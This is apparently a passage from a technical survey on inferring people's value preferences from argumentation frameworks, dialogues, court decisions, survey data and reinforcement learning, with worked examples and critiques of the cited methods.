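Adding an attack from C to A to Frank's original diagram shows how the third condition works. If Frank says that B does not defeat A and C does not defeat B, but C does defeat A, no ordering explains his answers. The two cancelled attacks require pleasure to rank above privacy and privacy above security. Pleasure then ranks above security, which would also cancel C's attack on A.

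Now suppose Frank says instead that B defeats A and C defeats B, but C does not defeat A. These answers meet all three conditions if he ranks pleasure above security and has never compared privacy with either. A complete ranking could not produce them, even with ties. Security would have to rank at least as high as privacy, and privacy at least as high as pleasure, so C's attack on A would succeed. An observer who assumes that everyone has a complete ranking would wrongly call Frank inconsistent.

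If the observer does not know the attacks, one person's reports are always rationalisable. The observer can assume that the reported defeats are the only attacks and that the person has no preferences at all. This explanation is useless for value inference, but reports from several people can rule it out. Suppose three people discuss A and B:

- Frank says that A defeats B.
- Harold says that B defeats A.
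- Grace says that neither defeats the other.

Frank and Harold can both report a defeat only if A and B attack each other. To cancel both attacks, Grace would then have to rank pleasure above privacy and also privacy above pleasure. No orderings explain all three reports, whatever values the observer assigns to the arguments. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating platform could respond to such a failure with a question, such as asking Grace whether she really sees no conflict between the two arguments.

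### When fitting the labels becomes hard

If the number of values is unlimited, a program can quickly test each person's reports separately. It treats every defeat that anyone reports as an attack, and can give each argument its own value if the labels are unknown. But an explanation with as many values as arguments reveals little about what people care about in general, so an observer who has to work out the labels would prefer a few values that explain many arguments.

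Airiau and colleagues prove that finding such an explanation is NP-complete when different people know different arguments and the limit is three or more values. Their proof uses the problem of colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Each country becomes an argument, each border becomes an attack, and each pair of arguments is known to just one person, who reports no defeat. If one argument in the pair attacks the other, that person must be cancelling the attack, so the two arguments need different values. Explaining everyone's reports with three values is then the same as colouring the map with three colours.

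In a longer journal version of the paper, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) show that the problem becomes easy again if everyone knows the same arguments and at most two values are allowed. They leave open the case where only one of these restrictions holds. The hardness result does not affect an observer who already has the labels and can therefore still check each person separately.

The longer version also considers two reasons someone might leave out an argument: they may never have heard it, or they may refuse to discuss the value behind it. In one example with three people and six arguments, two values are enough to explain the reports if people don't know the missing arguments, but at least five are needed if they omit arguments because the values are taboo. The same ambiguity arises when Frank never mentions his safety to an app.

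### A hydroelectric project in Québec

Airiau and colleagues discuss a real decision that Tremblay and Abi-Zeid studied in 2016. A committee in Québec had considered a hydroelectric project with public participation. Tremblay and Abi-Zeid extracted 20 arguments from the debates and labelled them with seven values. The committee had accepted five of the arguments.

The researchers did not know exactly which diagram had guided the committee, so they applied technical constraints to their full diagram and obtained 18 smaller candidate diagrams. They combined these with orderings of the seven values and checked how often the recommended decision matched the real one. Seven values have 5,040 strict rankings, so 18 diagrams allow 90,720 combinations.

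Airiau and colleagues point out that choosing the 18 diagrams required several judgement calls. They suggest that their method could be used to work backwards from the five accepted arguments, by first finding diagrams that would lead to this set and then testing whether value preferences could have produced those diagrams. They do not carry this out.

For any one of the 18 diagrams, the corrected version of FIND AUDIENCE would build the fitting rankings directly from the committee's five arguments, without testing all 5,040 rankings. This works only if the committee accepted no other arguments. A committee may agree with an argument but leave it out of its decision because it made no difference, just as Frank would be unlikely to mention C when explaining why he stayed silent.

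A group's decision may also not reflect any single ordering of values. Its members may have accepted the same five arguments for different reasons, or reached a compromise that none of their orderings supports.

### What if the diagram or the record is wrong?

All these methods assume that their inputs are correct. FIND AUDIENCE requires every attack, every label and an error-free record of the accepted arguments. Rationalisability can work without known attacks or labels, but it still assumes that people's reports are accurate. Small changes to Frank's case show how much this assumption matters. In each row, Frank actually accepts A and C.

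| Change to the original case | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|
| None | Security ranks above privacy |
| A also attacks B | Privacy does not rank first |
| B promotes security instead of privacy | Nothing about the ordering |
| The observer wrongly records that Frank accepts B too | Pleasure ranks above privacy, and privacy above security |
| The observer fails to record that Frank accepts A | No ordering fits |

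A modeller could easily label B with security, reasoning that hiding Harold's location keeps him safe. C would then defeat B under every ordering, so whether Frank accepts A and C would not depend on his values.

The fourth row is the most worrying because one wrong entry reverses the ranking of privacy and security, and the algorithm still returns a complete ordering with no sign of a problem. When the algorithm fails, as in the last row, the observer at least knows to look again.

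One remedy would be to look for the ordering whose predictions differ least from the record. *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* leaves this idea, allowing a limited number of mismatches, to future work. This remedy would not help much in the last row, where the record contains only C. Five of the six orderings predict a set that differs from the record by one argument, so the observer could exclude only L ≻ P ≻ S. Records of many decisions might separate the orderings better if Frank's preferences stay the same across decisions.

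### Combining the orderings of several people

An agent that acts for a group may need a single ordering of values. Airiau and colleagues suggest inferring each person's ordering and then combining them with a voting rule. They recommend this only if the group's reports are rationalisable, since otherwise people may disagree about the labels or the meaning of the arguments as well as about priorities.

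Lisowski and colleagues test this approach on a debate about banning diesel cars from a city. The debate has seven arguments and four values. The argument for the ban promotes environmental responsibility. The argument that artisans cannot afford new vehicles promotes social fairness and attacks the argument for the ban. The argument that the city cannot afford extra costs promotes economic viability and attacks a proposal to subsidise the artisans.

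Three experts rank the values, and the Borda rule combines their rankings. It gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third place. The last column shows the totals if Expert 2 swaps the two lowest-ranked values.

| Value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total | Total after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
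| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With the original rankings, social fairness beats environmental responsibility, so the argument about artisans defeats the argument for the ban, and the group rejects the ban. After the exchange, the two values tie, and the example's tie-breaking rule favours environmental responsibility, so the attack fails and the group accepts the argument for the ban.

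No attack in the debate connects social fairness with infrastructure efficiency, so Expert 2 reports the same defeats whichever value ranks higher. An observer could not tell from those reports which ranking Expert 2 holds, yet whether the group accepts the ban depends on which one is used.

Other voting rules do not avoid this problem. Lisowski and colleagues prove that the group result does not depend on such arbitrary choices only if the rule ranks each pair of values solely by how people rank that pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, with three or more options, any such rule that respects unanimous preferences must copy one person's ranking. The problem disappears if there are only two values, or if, for every two values, the diagram has an attack between an argument for one and an argument for the other.

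A group could instead vote on each attack directly, without inferring anyone's ordering, but the result may not fit any ordering. Suppose three arguments for different values attack one another in a ring, and each of three people thinks a different attack is the only one that succeeds. Each person's view fits some ordering. But each attack is voted down two to one, and no ordering makes every attack in a ring fail.

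Lisowski and colleagues propose a compromise: the designer decides in advance which ordering to infer from each person's reports. The program then combines those orderings and applies the result to the diagram. This guarantees that an ordering supports the group's view and that the same reports always lead to the same decision. It does not make the inferred orderings more accurate, and in the diesel debate the designer's choice for Expert 2 could still determine the outcome.

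Elessar avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, by collecting numerical ratings, but it has to assume that different people's ratings are comparable.

People may also misreport their orderings on purpose. *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) studies this possibility. In the diesel debate, for example, Expert 2 ranks environmental responsibility above social fairness, but the totals from honest reports rank social fairness higher. Expert 2 can make the group's ordering match Expert 2's true ordering by swapping the two lowest values in the reported one. Nobody could detect the swap from the reported defeats.

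Lisowski also considers a single agent that wants to accept a particular argument and looks for the ordering closest to its own that allows this. If Frank ranks privacy first, security second and pleasure last, he only has to swap the first two to justify posting. An observer who inferred his ordering from the arguments he then accepted would find the ranking that suited his decision instead of his original one.

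Lisowski and colleagues' methods for groups also require everyone to agree on the arguments and the value behind each one. If Frank and Grace meant different things by security, they would not meet this condition, and combining their rankings would hide that disagreement.

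## What do dialogues and decided cases reveal about an agent's values?

FIND AUDIENCE needs a complete record of the arguments an agent accepts, which observers rarely have. They hear a conversation one proposal or objection at a time, and from a court case they may learn only who won and what each side argued. Researchers have proposed ways to infer value preferences from both kinds of evidence.

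### How a speaker estimates the listener's values

Black and Atkinson's rules for attacks between arguments about actions are part of a dialogue system in which two agents look for an action that both can accept. On its turn, an agent can propose an action with an argument for it, object to an action, agree to one, or offer to end the dialogue. Each agent knows only its own arguments and those it has heard. The two can agree on an action for different reasons, so neither has to change its value ordering.

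A speaker does best to argue from a value that matters to the listener, so it tries to guess the listener's winning value, which is the value behind the arguments for actions that the listener accepts. A listener has at most one winning value, and it may not be the value the listener ranks highest. If Frank puts security first but no available action promotes security, then security cannot be his winning value. Black and Atkinson prove that a correct guess guarantees agreement if there is an action that both agents would accept after hearing every argument and that the speaker finds acceptable at some point in the dialogue.

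The speaker gives each value a score between 0 and 1 for how confident it is that this is the winning value. It can start with 0.5 for every value, use what it learned in past conversations, or assume that the listener's preferences resemble its own. When the listener does not agree to an argument, the speaker lowers the score of the value behind it. How much it lowers the score depends on what it has left to say.

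| Does the speaker have another argument for the same value? | Does it have an unspoken objection to any action? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | subtract 0.1 |
| yes | no | subtract 0.2 |
| no | yes | subtract 0.4 |
| no | no | set to 0 |

A refusal is weaker evidence about the listener's values when the speaker has more left to say. Another argument for the same value might support an action the listener likes better, or an unspoken objection might rule out a rival action the listener currently prefers.

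### The restaurant and the picnic

Black and Atkinson illustrate the method with two agents planning a Saturday together. The speaker ranks company first, then distance (doing something nearby), variety and money. The listener ranks them in reverse order. The speaker can argue for a restaurant because of the company, and for a picnic because of the company, the short distance or the low cost. The listener can object that the restaurant is far away and that a picnic would not be a change.

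| Exchange | Company | Distance | Variety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener opens the dialogue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The speaker proposes the restaurant for the company, and the listener objects that it is far away | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The speaker proposes a picnic because it is nearby, and the listener objects that it lacks variety | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The speaker proposes a picnic because it is cheap, and both agree | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

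The score for company falls by 0.2 because the speaker could still propose a picnic for the company and has no unspoken objections. The score for distance falls to 0 because the speaker has no other argument based on distance. The paper gives 0.7 here, which does not follow from its own rule. Company and money are then tied, and the speaker happens to try money. If the speaker had tried company first, the listener would have rejected it, and the speaker would have tried money one exchange later.

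The listener's three replies imply its whole value ordering. It rejected an appeal to company because of distance, rejected an appeal to distance because of variety, and then accepted the cheap picnic despite its lack of variety. So it ranks money above variety, variety above distance, and distance above company. The final scores are less informative, because money and company have the same score even though the listener ranks them first and last.

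That inference assumes each objection was the listener's real reason. But in this system, an agent with several objections voices the one it expects the other agent to care about most, which may not be its real reason.

### Limits of the listener model

The scores can only fall, because Black and Atkinson give no rule for raising them, even after the listener accepts an argument. They say the method is incomplete without such a rule. The steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are in the right order, but their exact sizes are arbitrary. Black and Atkinson suggest refining them with empirical work but did not test the method on people.

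The last row of the scoring table also contains a mistake. Black and Atkinson state that a value whose score drops to 0 under this rule cannot be the winning value, but the proof overlooks arguments that only the listener knows. Suppose the speaker's only argument is that a restaurant is cheap. The listener, who ranks distance first and money second, rejects the restaurant as too far away and proposes a picnic in the park because it is cheap. The park's distance counts neither for nor against the picnic. The speaker then sets the score for money to 0, although money is the listener's winning value.

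A refusal may also have nothing to do with values. For example, the listener might think that the restaurant is closed on Saturdays. Black and Atkinson exclude such cases by assuming that the agents have already settled any disputes about the facts. *TruthSplit* (2026), a system that uses language models to compare perspectives, instead tries to separate disagreements about value priorities from those that come from different definitions or assumptions. Even when a reply concerns values, the observer has to work out which ones. "It's too far" could be about time, effort or the price of a taxi.

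### Black and Bentley's simulation

Two agents can agree on an action that neither would accept if it knew what the other knows. Suppose one friend knows that the park charges for entry but cares about distance, not money, and the other knows that it is far away but cares about money, not distance. If neither mentions the drawback they know about, they may choose the park and both regret it.

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) measured how well such dialogues work overall. Their program generated random arguments for and against two to ten actions, based on two to ten values. It gave each of two agents half of the arguments and a random value ordering. They ran 1,000 dialogues for every combination of settings, about 1.8 million in total. They compared the dialogues with a simple consensus method in which the agents exchange no arguments and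 look for an action both already accept.

Each result received a score from 0 to 3. An agreed action scored 3 if both agents would still accept it after hearing every argument, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. If the agents failed to agree, the result scored 0.

- The consensus method failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings.
- Whenever the consensus method succeeded, the dialogue did too.
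- The consensus method had the higher score in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions to choose from, a tie was more common than a win for dialogue.
- When the agents held more than about 80% of all possible arguments, they were likely to agree on an action that neither would have accepted with full information. (With only two values, the figure was about 95%.)

These results show only that exchanging some arguments is better than exchanging none. Black and Bentley did not compare dialogue with pooling all the arguments, which would always reveal an action acceptable to both agents if one existed. They also doubt that their random arguments resemble real ones, since objections to an action may be less common in practice than reasons for it.

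The simulation does not test value inference either, because the agents choose among their arguments without modelling the listener. It could easily be adapted to do so, since the program contains each agent's true value ordering. Researchers could check how often the value the speaker scores highest is the listener's actual winning value.

### What a court's decision implies about values

Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003), in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, infer value preferences from court decisions. They describe each case by its factors, which are features that favour one side. They link each factor to a value that a decision for that side would promote. If both sides have factors, the decision shows that the winner's factors outweighed the loser's. It follows that the winner's set of values outranked the loser's.

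The examples are old disputes about wild animals. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, Keeble made his living by luring ducks to his pond and shooting them, until Hickeringill maliciously scared them away with guns. Keeble won the case, and two factors favoured him: he was earning a living, which promotes productivity, and he was on his own land, which promotes property rights. One factor favoured Hickeringill, which was that Keeble had not yet caught the ducks. Requiring capture keeps the law clear and so promotes a third value, less litigation.

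If the land did not matter, the decision shows that productivity outranks less litigation. If it did, the decision shows only that productivity and property together outrank less litigation. The table applies both readings to three later cases, the first two of which are hypothetical.

| Later case | Plaintiff's values | Defendant's values | If the land did not matter | If the land mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
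| A neighbour scares away rabbits that a professional trapper was hunting on his own land | productivity, property | less litigation | plaintiff wins | plaintiff wins |
| The same happens to a professional duck hunter on common land | productivity | less litigation | plaintiff wins | not settled |
| *Young v Hitchens* | productivity | productivity, less litigation | not settled | not settled |

The trapper's case follows from Keeble's on either reading because the factors are the same, but the duck hunter's follows only if Keeble's land was irrelevant. Bench-Capon and Sartor say that choosing between such readings requires consulting the full text of the decisions.

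In *Young v Hitchens*, Hitchens took a shoal of fish while Young was closing his net around it. Both men fished for a living, so both could appeal to productivity, and Keeble's victory does not settle the case. The court found for Hitchens, which Bench-Capon and Sartor explain by adding a preference for productivity and less litigation together over productivity alone. This preference is plausible, since a decision for Hitchens promotes everything that a decision for Young does, as well as less litigation. But it does not come from Keeble's case, and they point out that promoting two values can be worse than promoting one if the two are incompatible.

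In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues reach the same result by cancelling the value both sides share. They also treat the step from a decision to a value preference as an argument open to challenge. That argument assumes that the value credited with the victory was the strongest on the winner's side. If another precedent showed that property outranks productivity, Keeble might have won because of his land, and his case would no longer show that productivity outranks less litigation.

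Some decisions imply no preference. In *Pierson v Post*, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post lost, but on Bench-Capon and Sartor's description he had no factor on his side, so the court had nothing to outweigh. A dissenting opinion argued that fox hunting was useful enough to deserve legal protection. If that counts as a factor, the same decision implies a preference for less litigation over the benefit of killing foxes. The inferred preferences therefore depend on the description of the case, much as FIND AUDIENCE's result depends on the diagram.

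### Decisions that do not fit together

A series of decisions may not fit any ordering. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a plaintiff loses despite having more factors in their favour and fewer against than another plaintiff who wins. A third case can resemble both, and the precedents then support opposite results. The paper proposes resolving such conflicts by considering when each case was decided and by which court. This makes sense for settling the law, but for value inference the conflict may mean that the judges had different values, or that a society's values changed.

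Even a consistent series of decisions may not reflect the judges' own values. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, precedent sometimes obliges judges to follow decisions they disagree with. Cases are most informative when judges can find a relevant difference from every precedent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that judges are then free to decide for either side, and that their values determine the outcome.

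A personal agent could treat its user's past choices as precedents, but it should hold the user to them less strictly. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) proposes that precedents in ethics should supply arguments that other arguments can override. If Frank hid his location at a hospital last year, his agent has a reason to hide it there again, but Frank may have changed his mind since.

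### Judges who agree for different reasons

Judges on the same court often disagree. From 2000 to 2018, 36% of US Supreme Court decisions were unanimous and 19% were split five to four, according to figures cited by Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*. Judges can also vote the same way for different reasons. In *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a waitress sued the company after a bottle exploded in her hand. Chief Justice Gibson of the California Supreme Court found for her because the company had presumably been negligent. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but thought that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were negligent.

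Wyner and Zurek, in *On Legal Teleological Reasoning*, model this with minimum levels for each value, as in the ASPIC+ filter they developed with Wallner. Their two judges accept that the company should pay but share none of the premises for this conclusion.

Zurek and colleagues instead give each judge a numerical weight for each value and estimate how far holding the company responsible would promote or demote that value in different circumstances. A judge holds the company responsible if the total weighted promotion is at least as large as the total weighted demotion. In the table, the weights in brackets are for public good and fairness. Ishmael is an invented judge. All three judges give a third value, enterprise, a weight of 0.

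| Cause of the defect | Effect on public good | Effect on fairness | Gibson (3, 5) | Ishmael (6, 7) | Traynor (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed negligence (*Escola*) | +2 | −1 | yes (6 to 5) | yes (12 to 7) | yes (16 to 4) |
| No negligence | +4 | −3 | no (12 to 15) | yes (24 to 21) | yes (32 to 12) |
| Sabotage by an employee | +6 | −5 | no (18 to 25) | yes (36 to 35) | yes (48 to 20) |
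| Sabotage by an outsider | +8 | −7 | no (24 to 35) | no (48 to 49) | yes (64 to 28) |

Gibson ranks fairness above public good and Traynor does the reverse, yet both vote for the waitress in *Escola*. On these numbers, a vote for her shows only that a judge gives public good at least half as much weight as fairness.

The judges' opinions reveal more about their values than their votes do, because the opinions indicate how each judge would decide other cases. A judge like Gibson, who would not hold the company responsible without negligence, must give public good less than three quarters of the weight he gives fairness, and therefore ranks fairness first. Traynor's support for strict liability does not prove that he ranks public good first, because a judge with weights of 7 for public good and 8 for fairness would also make the company pay in every case.

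This analysis depends on the numbers in the table, which Zurek and colleagues chose themselves. They set Gibson's and Traynor's weights to match the two opinions rather than estimating them from a record of votes. The model therefore shows how judges with different values could reach the same result, but it is not evidence that anyone can recover those values from real decisions.

### Speakers who argue from values they do not hold

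Black and Atkinson assume that agents do not mislead each other. Even so, the speaker in their example wins agreement to the picnic by arguing from money, the value it ranks last. Their system lets an agent support an acceptable action with any argument for it, including one the agent itself rejects. The speaker's own reason for the picnic is the company, but it never gives that reason for it. An observer who took its last two proposals at face value would think it cared mainly about distance and money.

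A speaker can also mislead by leaving something out, even when everything they say is true. Suppose Frank ranks pleasure first, privacy second and security last. In the original Times Square diagram, he accepts all three arguments and posts his location. When Grace asks why, he mentions that he enjoys sharing it (A) and that his family could otherwise not find him (C), because he knows that she worries about his safety, but he doesn't mention Harold's privacy (B). FIND AUDIENCE would infer from A and C that he ranks security above privacy, the reverse of his actual ranking.

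Listeners can mislead speakers too. In the picnic example, the listener could have refused the cheap picnic in the hope of a better offer. The speaker had no other argument based on money, so it would then have set the score for money to 0. Since scores never rise, it could not have corrected the mistake.

Lawyers in court argue for their clients whether or not they believe what they say, and Bench-Capon and Sartor expect each side to construct whatever theory of the precedents wins its case. Judges have more freedom to say what they think, but they may still prefer to present a decision as required by law. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that a GPT language model decided cases much as students did, and that students followed the law more closely than professional judges did. One explanation it considers is that language models learn from judicial opinions, in which judges do not always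 give their real reasons. If so, a program that inferred judges' values from their opinions would partly learn which values judges think it proper to cite.

An observer can reduce these errors by giving more weight to agreements than to proposals, since an agreement commits a person to an action. It can also compare the reasons a person gives to different listeners. If Frank tells Grace that he posted for safety and tells his friends that he posted for fun, his reasons probably depend more on the listener than on his values.

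Another remedy is to hold speakers to what they have said. Black and Atkinson mention earlier work by Bench-Capon in which a speaker can use the preferences an opponent has already expressed to oblige them to accept an argument. If Frank tells Grace that security matters more to him than privacy, she can later cite this to insist that he share his location when he would rather not. That gives him a reason to be honest, but only if he expects the subject to come up again and Grace to remember what he said.

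## Can value preferences be inferred from actions when norms also shape behaviour?

Actions are harder to fake than stated reasons, but a norm makes it unclear which values motivated them. For example, Frank could be staying silent because he cares about Harold's privacy or because he wants to avoid a quarrel.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide value inference into three steps:

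1. **Identification** finds the values that are relevant in a particular context.
2. **Estimation** works out how each person ranks those values.
3. **Aggregation** combines the individual rankings into one for the group.

Liscio and colleagues consider general lists such as Schwartz's too generic for the first step, because not every basic value matters to every decision and experts draw up the lists without involving the people concerned. For the second step, they share Murukannaiah and colleagues' distrust of hypothetical questions. Answers to questionnaires are also often incomplete, and the questions may leave out context that affects preferences. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic. They therefore want to infer values from people's actions and the justifications people give for them.

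The third step requires choosing between ethical principles. Suppose three people give pleasure weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. A utilitarian method picks the ranking closest to the majority, here a weight of about 0.3. An egalitarian method minimises the largest disagreement with any one person, which gives 0.5. The egalitarian result protects the person at 0.8, but it is easier to manipulate. If that person reports 1 instead, the egalitarian weight rises to 0.6, while the utilitarian weight does not change.

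### Points and reasons in a Dutch energy survey

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how individuals rank values from their choices and written reasons together. They used data from the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which consulted 1,376 people about energy policy in spring 2020. Each person divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead, leaving it to residents, or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. 876 of them explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 explanations.

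Four annotators had already labelled the explanations with values. The study uses the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mention it. Everyone starts with the same table of links between values and options, and the researchers compare five ways of getting from there to a personal ranking:

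- **Choices only.** Each value receives the points of every option to which it is relevant.
- **Reasons only.** Each value receives one point every time the person mentions it.
- **Reasons as tie-breakers.** The ranking comes from choices, but if two values tie, one that the person mentioned goes above one that they did not.
- **Reasons over choices.** If a person explains an option by one value but the ranking puts another value higher, the higher value loses its link to that option.
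- **Reasons compared across options.** If a person explains one option by leadership and another by self-determination, each of these values loses its link to the option explained by the other.

The fourth method has the largest effect. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Suppose this person explains only the fourth and sixth options, and gives nature and landscape as the reasons.

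| Value | Options to which it is relevant | Score from choices only | Score after the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | all six | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 | 30 |

The value "nature and landscape" moves from third place to first because the values above it lose points. The method only removes links between values and options, so if someone explains an option by a value that the starting table does not link to it, that value still gets none of the option's points. The printed procedure is also flawed, because when an explanation mentions two values, the higher-ranked one loses its link to the option even though the person gave it as a reason.

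To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read people's choices and explanations and judged which of two values each person ranked higher. They considered only pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. Where the evaluators agreed with each other, a combination of the last three methods matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method using choices alone. Using reasons alone worked almost as well as the combination.

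This is weaker support for reasons than it looks. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so the choices-only method gives it 100 points and ranks it first for every person, however they divide their points. A better table of links might have made choices more informative. The evaluators also found the task hard, agreeing on only 122 (45%) of the 269 pairs for which both gave a definite answer. They were judging strangers, so a method could match an informed person's interpretation of the survey and still miss what the participant meant.

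The rankings based on choices were very different from those based on reasons. On average, leadership ranked lowest when inferred from choices and highest when inferred from reasons.

### Asking the people whose reasons do not fit

A person's choices and stated reasons can appear not to match because a program misread the explanation or because the person really is inconsistent. For example, someone might support a solar panel subsidy that most supporters favour for sustainability, but write only about saving money. Liscio and colleagues propose that an agent ask such people what they meant, starting with those whose choices and reasons differ most.

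The distance between two rankings is a sum over every pair of values. A pair in opposite orders adds 2, and a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds 1. With five values, the distance runs from 0 to 20.

In the experiment, a language model learned to label the Dutch explanations with values. When trained on all the data, it reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 means finding every label and adding no wrong ones. Rankings based on its labels differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average, or roughly one reversed pair out of ten.

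The researchers then started again with labels from 10% of the participants and added more in rounds. In each round, the proposed strategy picked the 39 people with the largest mismatch. They compared this strategy with picking people at random and with picking the explanations the model was least certain about. All three strategies improved at about the same rate and came close to the full model's score with about 30% of the explanations.

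The distance measure partly explains why the new strategy did no better. A person who wrote almost nothing has a ranking full of ties, and a ranking that consists only of ties is 10 away from any strict ranking. The average distance between choices and reasons was 8, so the strategy tended to pick people who had written little and from whom the model had little to learn. The experiment also took the "answers" from the existing labels, so no participant could correct the program or think again, which is where asking people should help most.

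### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

The survey methods need a table that links options to values. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn these links from data as well. Value grounding establishes what a value means in a domain, for all agents, by scoring how far each action promotes it. Value system identification then finds the weight each agent gives to each value.

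Their running example has two routes across a city, scored for efficiency (time) and sustainability (fuel). Higher scores are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability takes the highway, although the city centre is faster. In a value-based argumentation framework (VAF), a driver who ranked efficiency first would take the city centre. An observer who sees this driver on the highway and assumes a strict ordering will therefore wrongly conclude that the driver does not rank efficiency first. With weights, the observer can conclude only that efficiency counts less than about 2.67 times as much as sustainability, and that figure depends on the units the modeller uses for time and fuel.

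For the first task, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use preference-based reinforcement learning. Experts compare two courses of action with respect to a single value and state how much better one is, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means equally good. If *A* is the score of the first course of action and *B* the score of the second, the comparison is

*e*<sup>*A*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*A*</sup> + *e*<sup>*B*</sup>).

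Comparing the city centre with the highway on sustainability gives 0.31. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the experts' comparisons. Observing people's choices would not be enough here, because if someone always picks the first of three actions, an observer learns nothing about how they rank the other two.

The second task uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. The program estimates the agent's weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often the simulated and real agents take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

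The method assumes that all agents understand the values in the same way, that they act on those values, and that a weighted sum of scores can represent their preferences. Frank and Grace would not meet the first assumption because they mean different things by security.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it, prepare equipment or gather information. One value, professionalism, means following good practice, such as not fighting a fierce fire without equipment. The other, proximity, means saving as many lives as possible at any risk. The network learned these meanings from 10,000 comparisons. The researchers then created six kinds of firefighter, from one who cares only about professionalism to one who cares only about proximity.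 The program recovered the weight each firefighter gave to the two values to within 0.002. With those weights, it ranked at least 99% of random pairs of action sequences as the firefighter would.

The second simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai. Drivers choose routes for sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (which is lower on fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The program reproduced the drivers' routes exactly for all ten combinations of weights, but it did not always find the right weights. The table shows some of the results, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

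| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver places no weight on sustainability, yet the program gives it a weight of 0.148. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to correlation. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the program can shift weight from one value to the other without changing the route. The way the simulated agents choose may also matter. The firefighters in the other simulation choose at random, with better actions more likely, so how often they take the second-best action shows how close it is to the best. The drivers always take the best route, so their choices don't provide this information.

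The method recovered the order of the drivers' values more accurately than the weights themselves. In all ten cases, whenever a driver's true weight for one value was higher than for another, the average learned weight was higher too. The method does not guarantee this, but it is a point in favour of using a VAF, which needs only the ordering.

Both tests were easier than real life. The simulated agents followed exactly the kind of rule the program assumes. The program also had access to each agent's full pattern of behaviour, whereas a real observer would have a limited number of examples. In the road simulation, the network's only inputs were fuel use, discomfort and time, the three quantities that define the values.

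The model does not represent norms explicitly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that it can account for their effects through the consequences of actions, for example by including the chance that a violation is punished. This requires the modeller to know about the punishment. If drivers avoid fast roads because of speed cameras, and the modeller has left the cameras out, the program will infer that those drivers care about comfort.

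### Games with and without a threat

Economic experiments offer a simpler setting because the experimenter controls what each choice leads to. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A player who wanted only money would keep everything. *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008) explains people's choices by their preferences among social values. The approach needs no numerical utilities or weights, and the preferences emerge from the reasoning.

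Value-based argumentation has also been used to interpret a framing effect, in which people choose differently when an experimenter presents the same choice in another way. This is hard to explain if people maximise expected utility. A value-based account can explain it more easily, since a new presentation can bring another value to mind and so add an argument, while the person's ordering of values stays the same. That flexibility also makes it easy to fit the model to known results, as with the weights for the Ultimatum Game. A stricter test would use a player's ordering from one game to predict the same player's choices in another.

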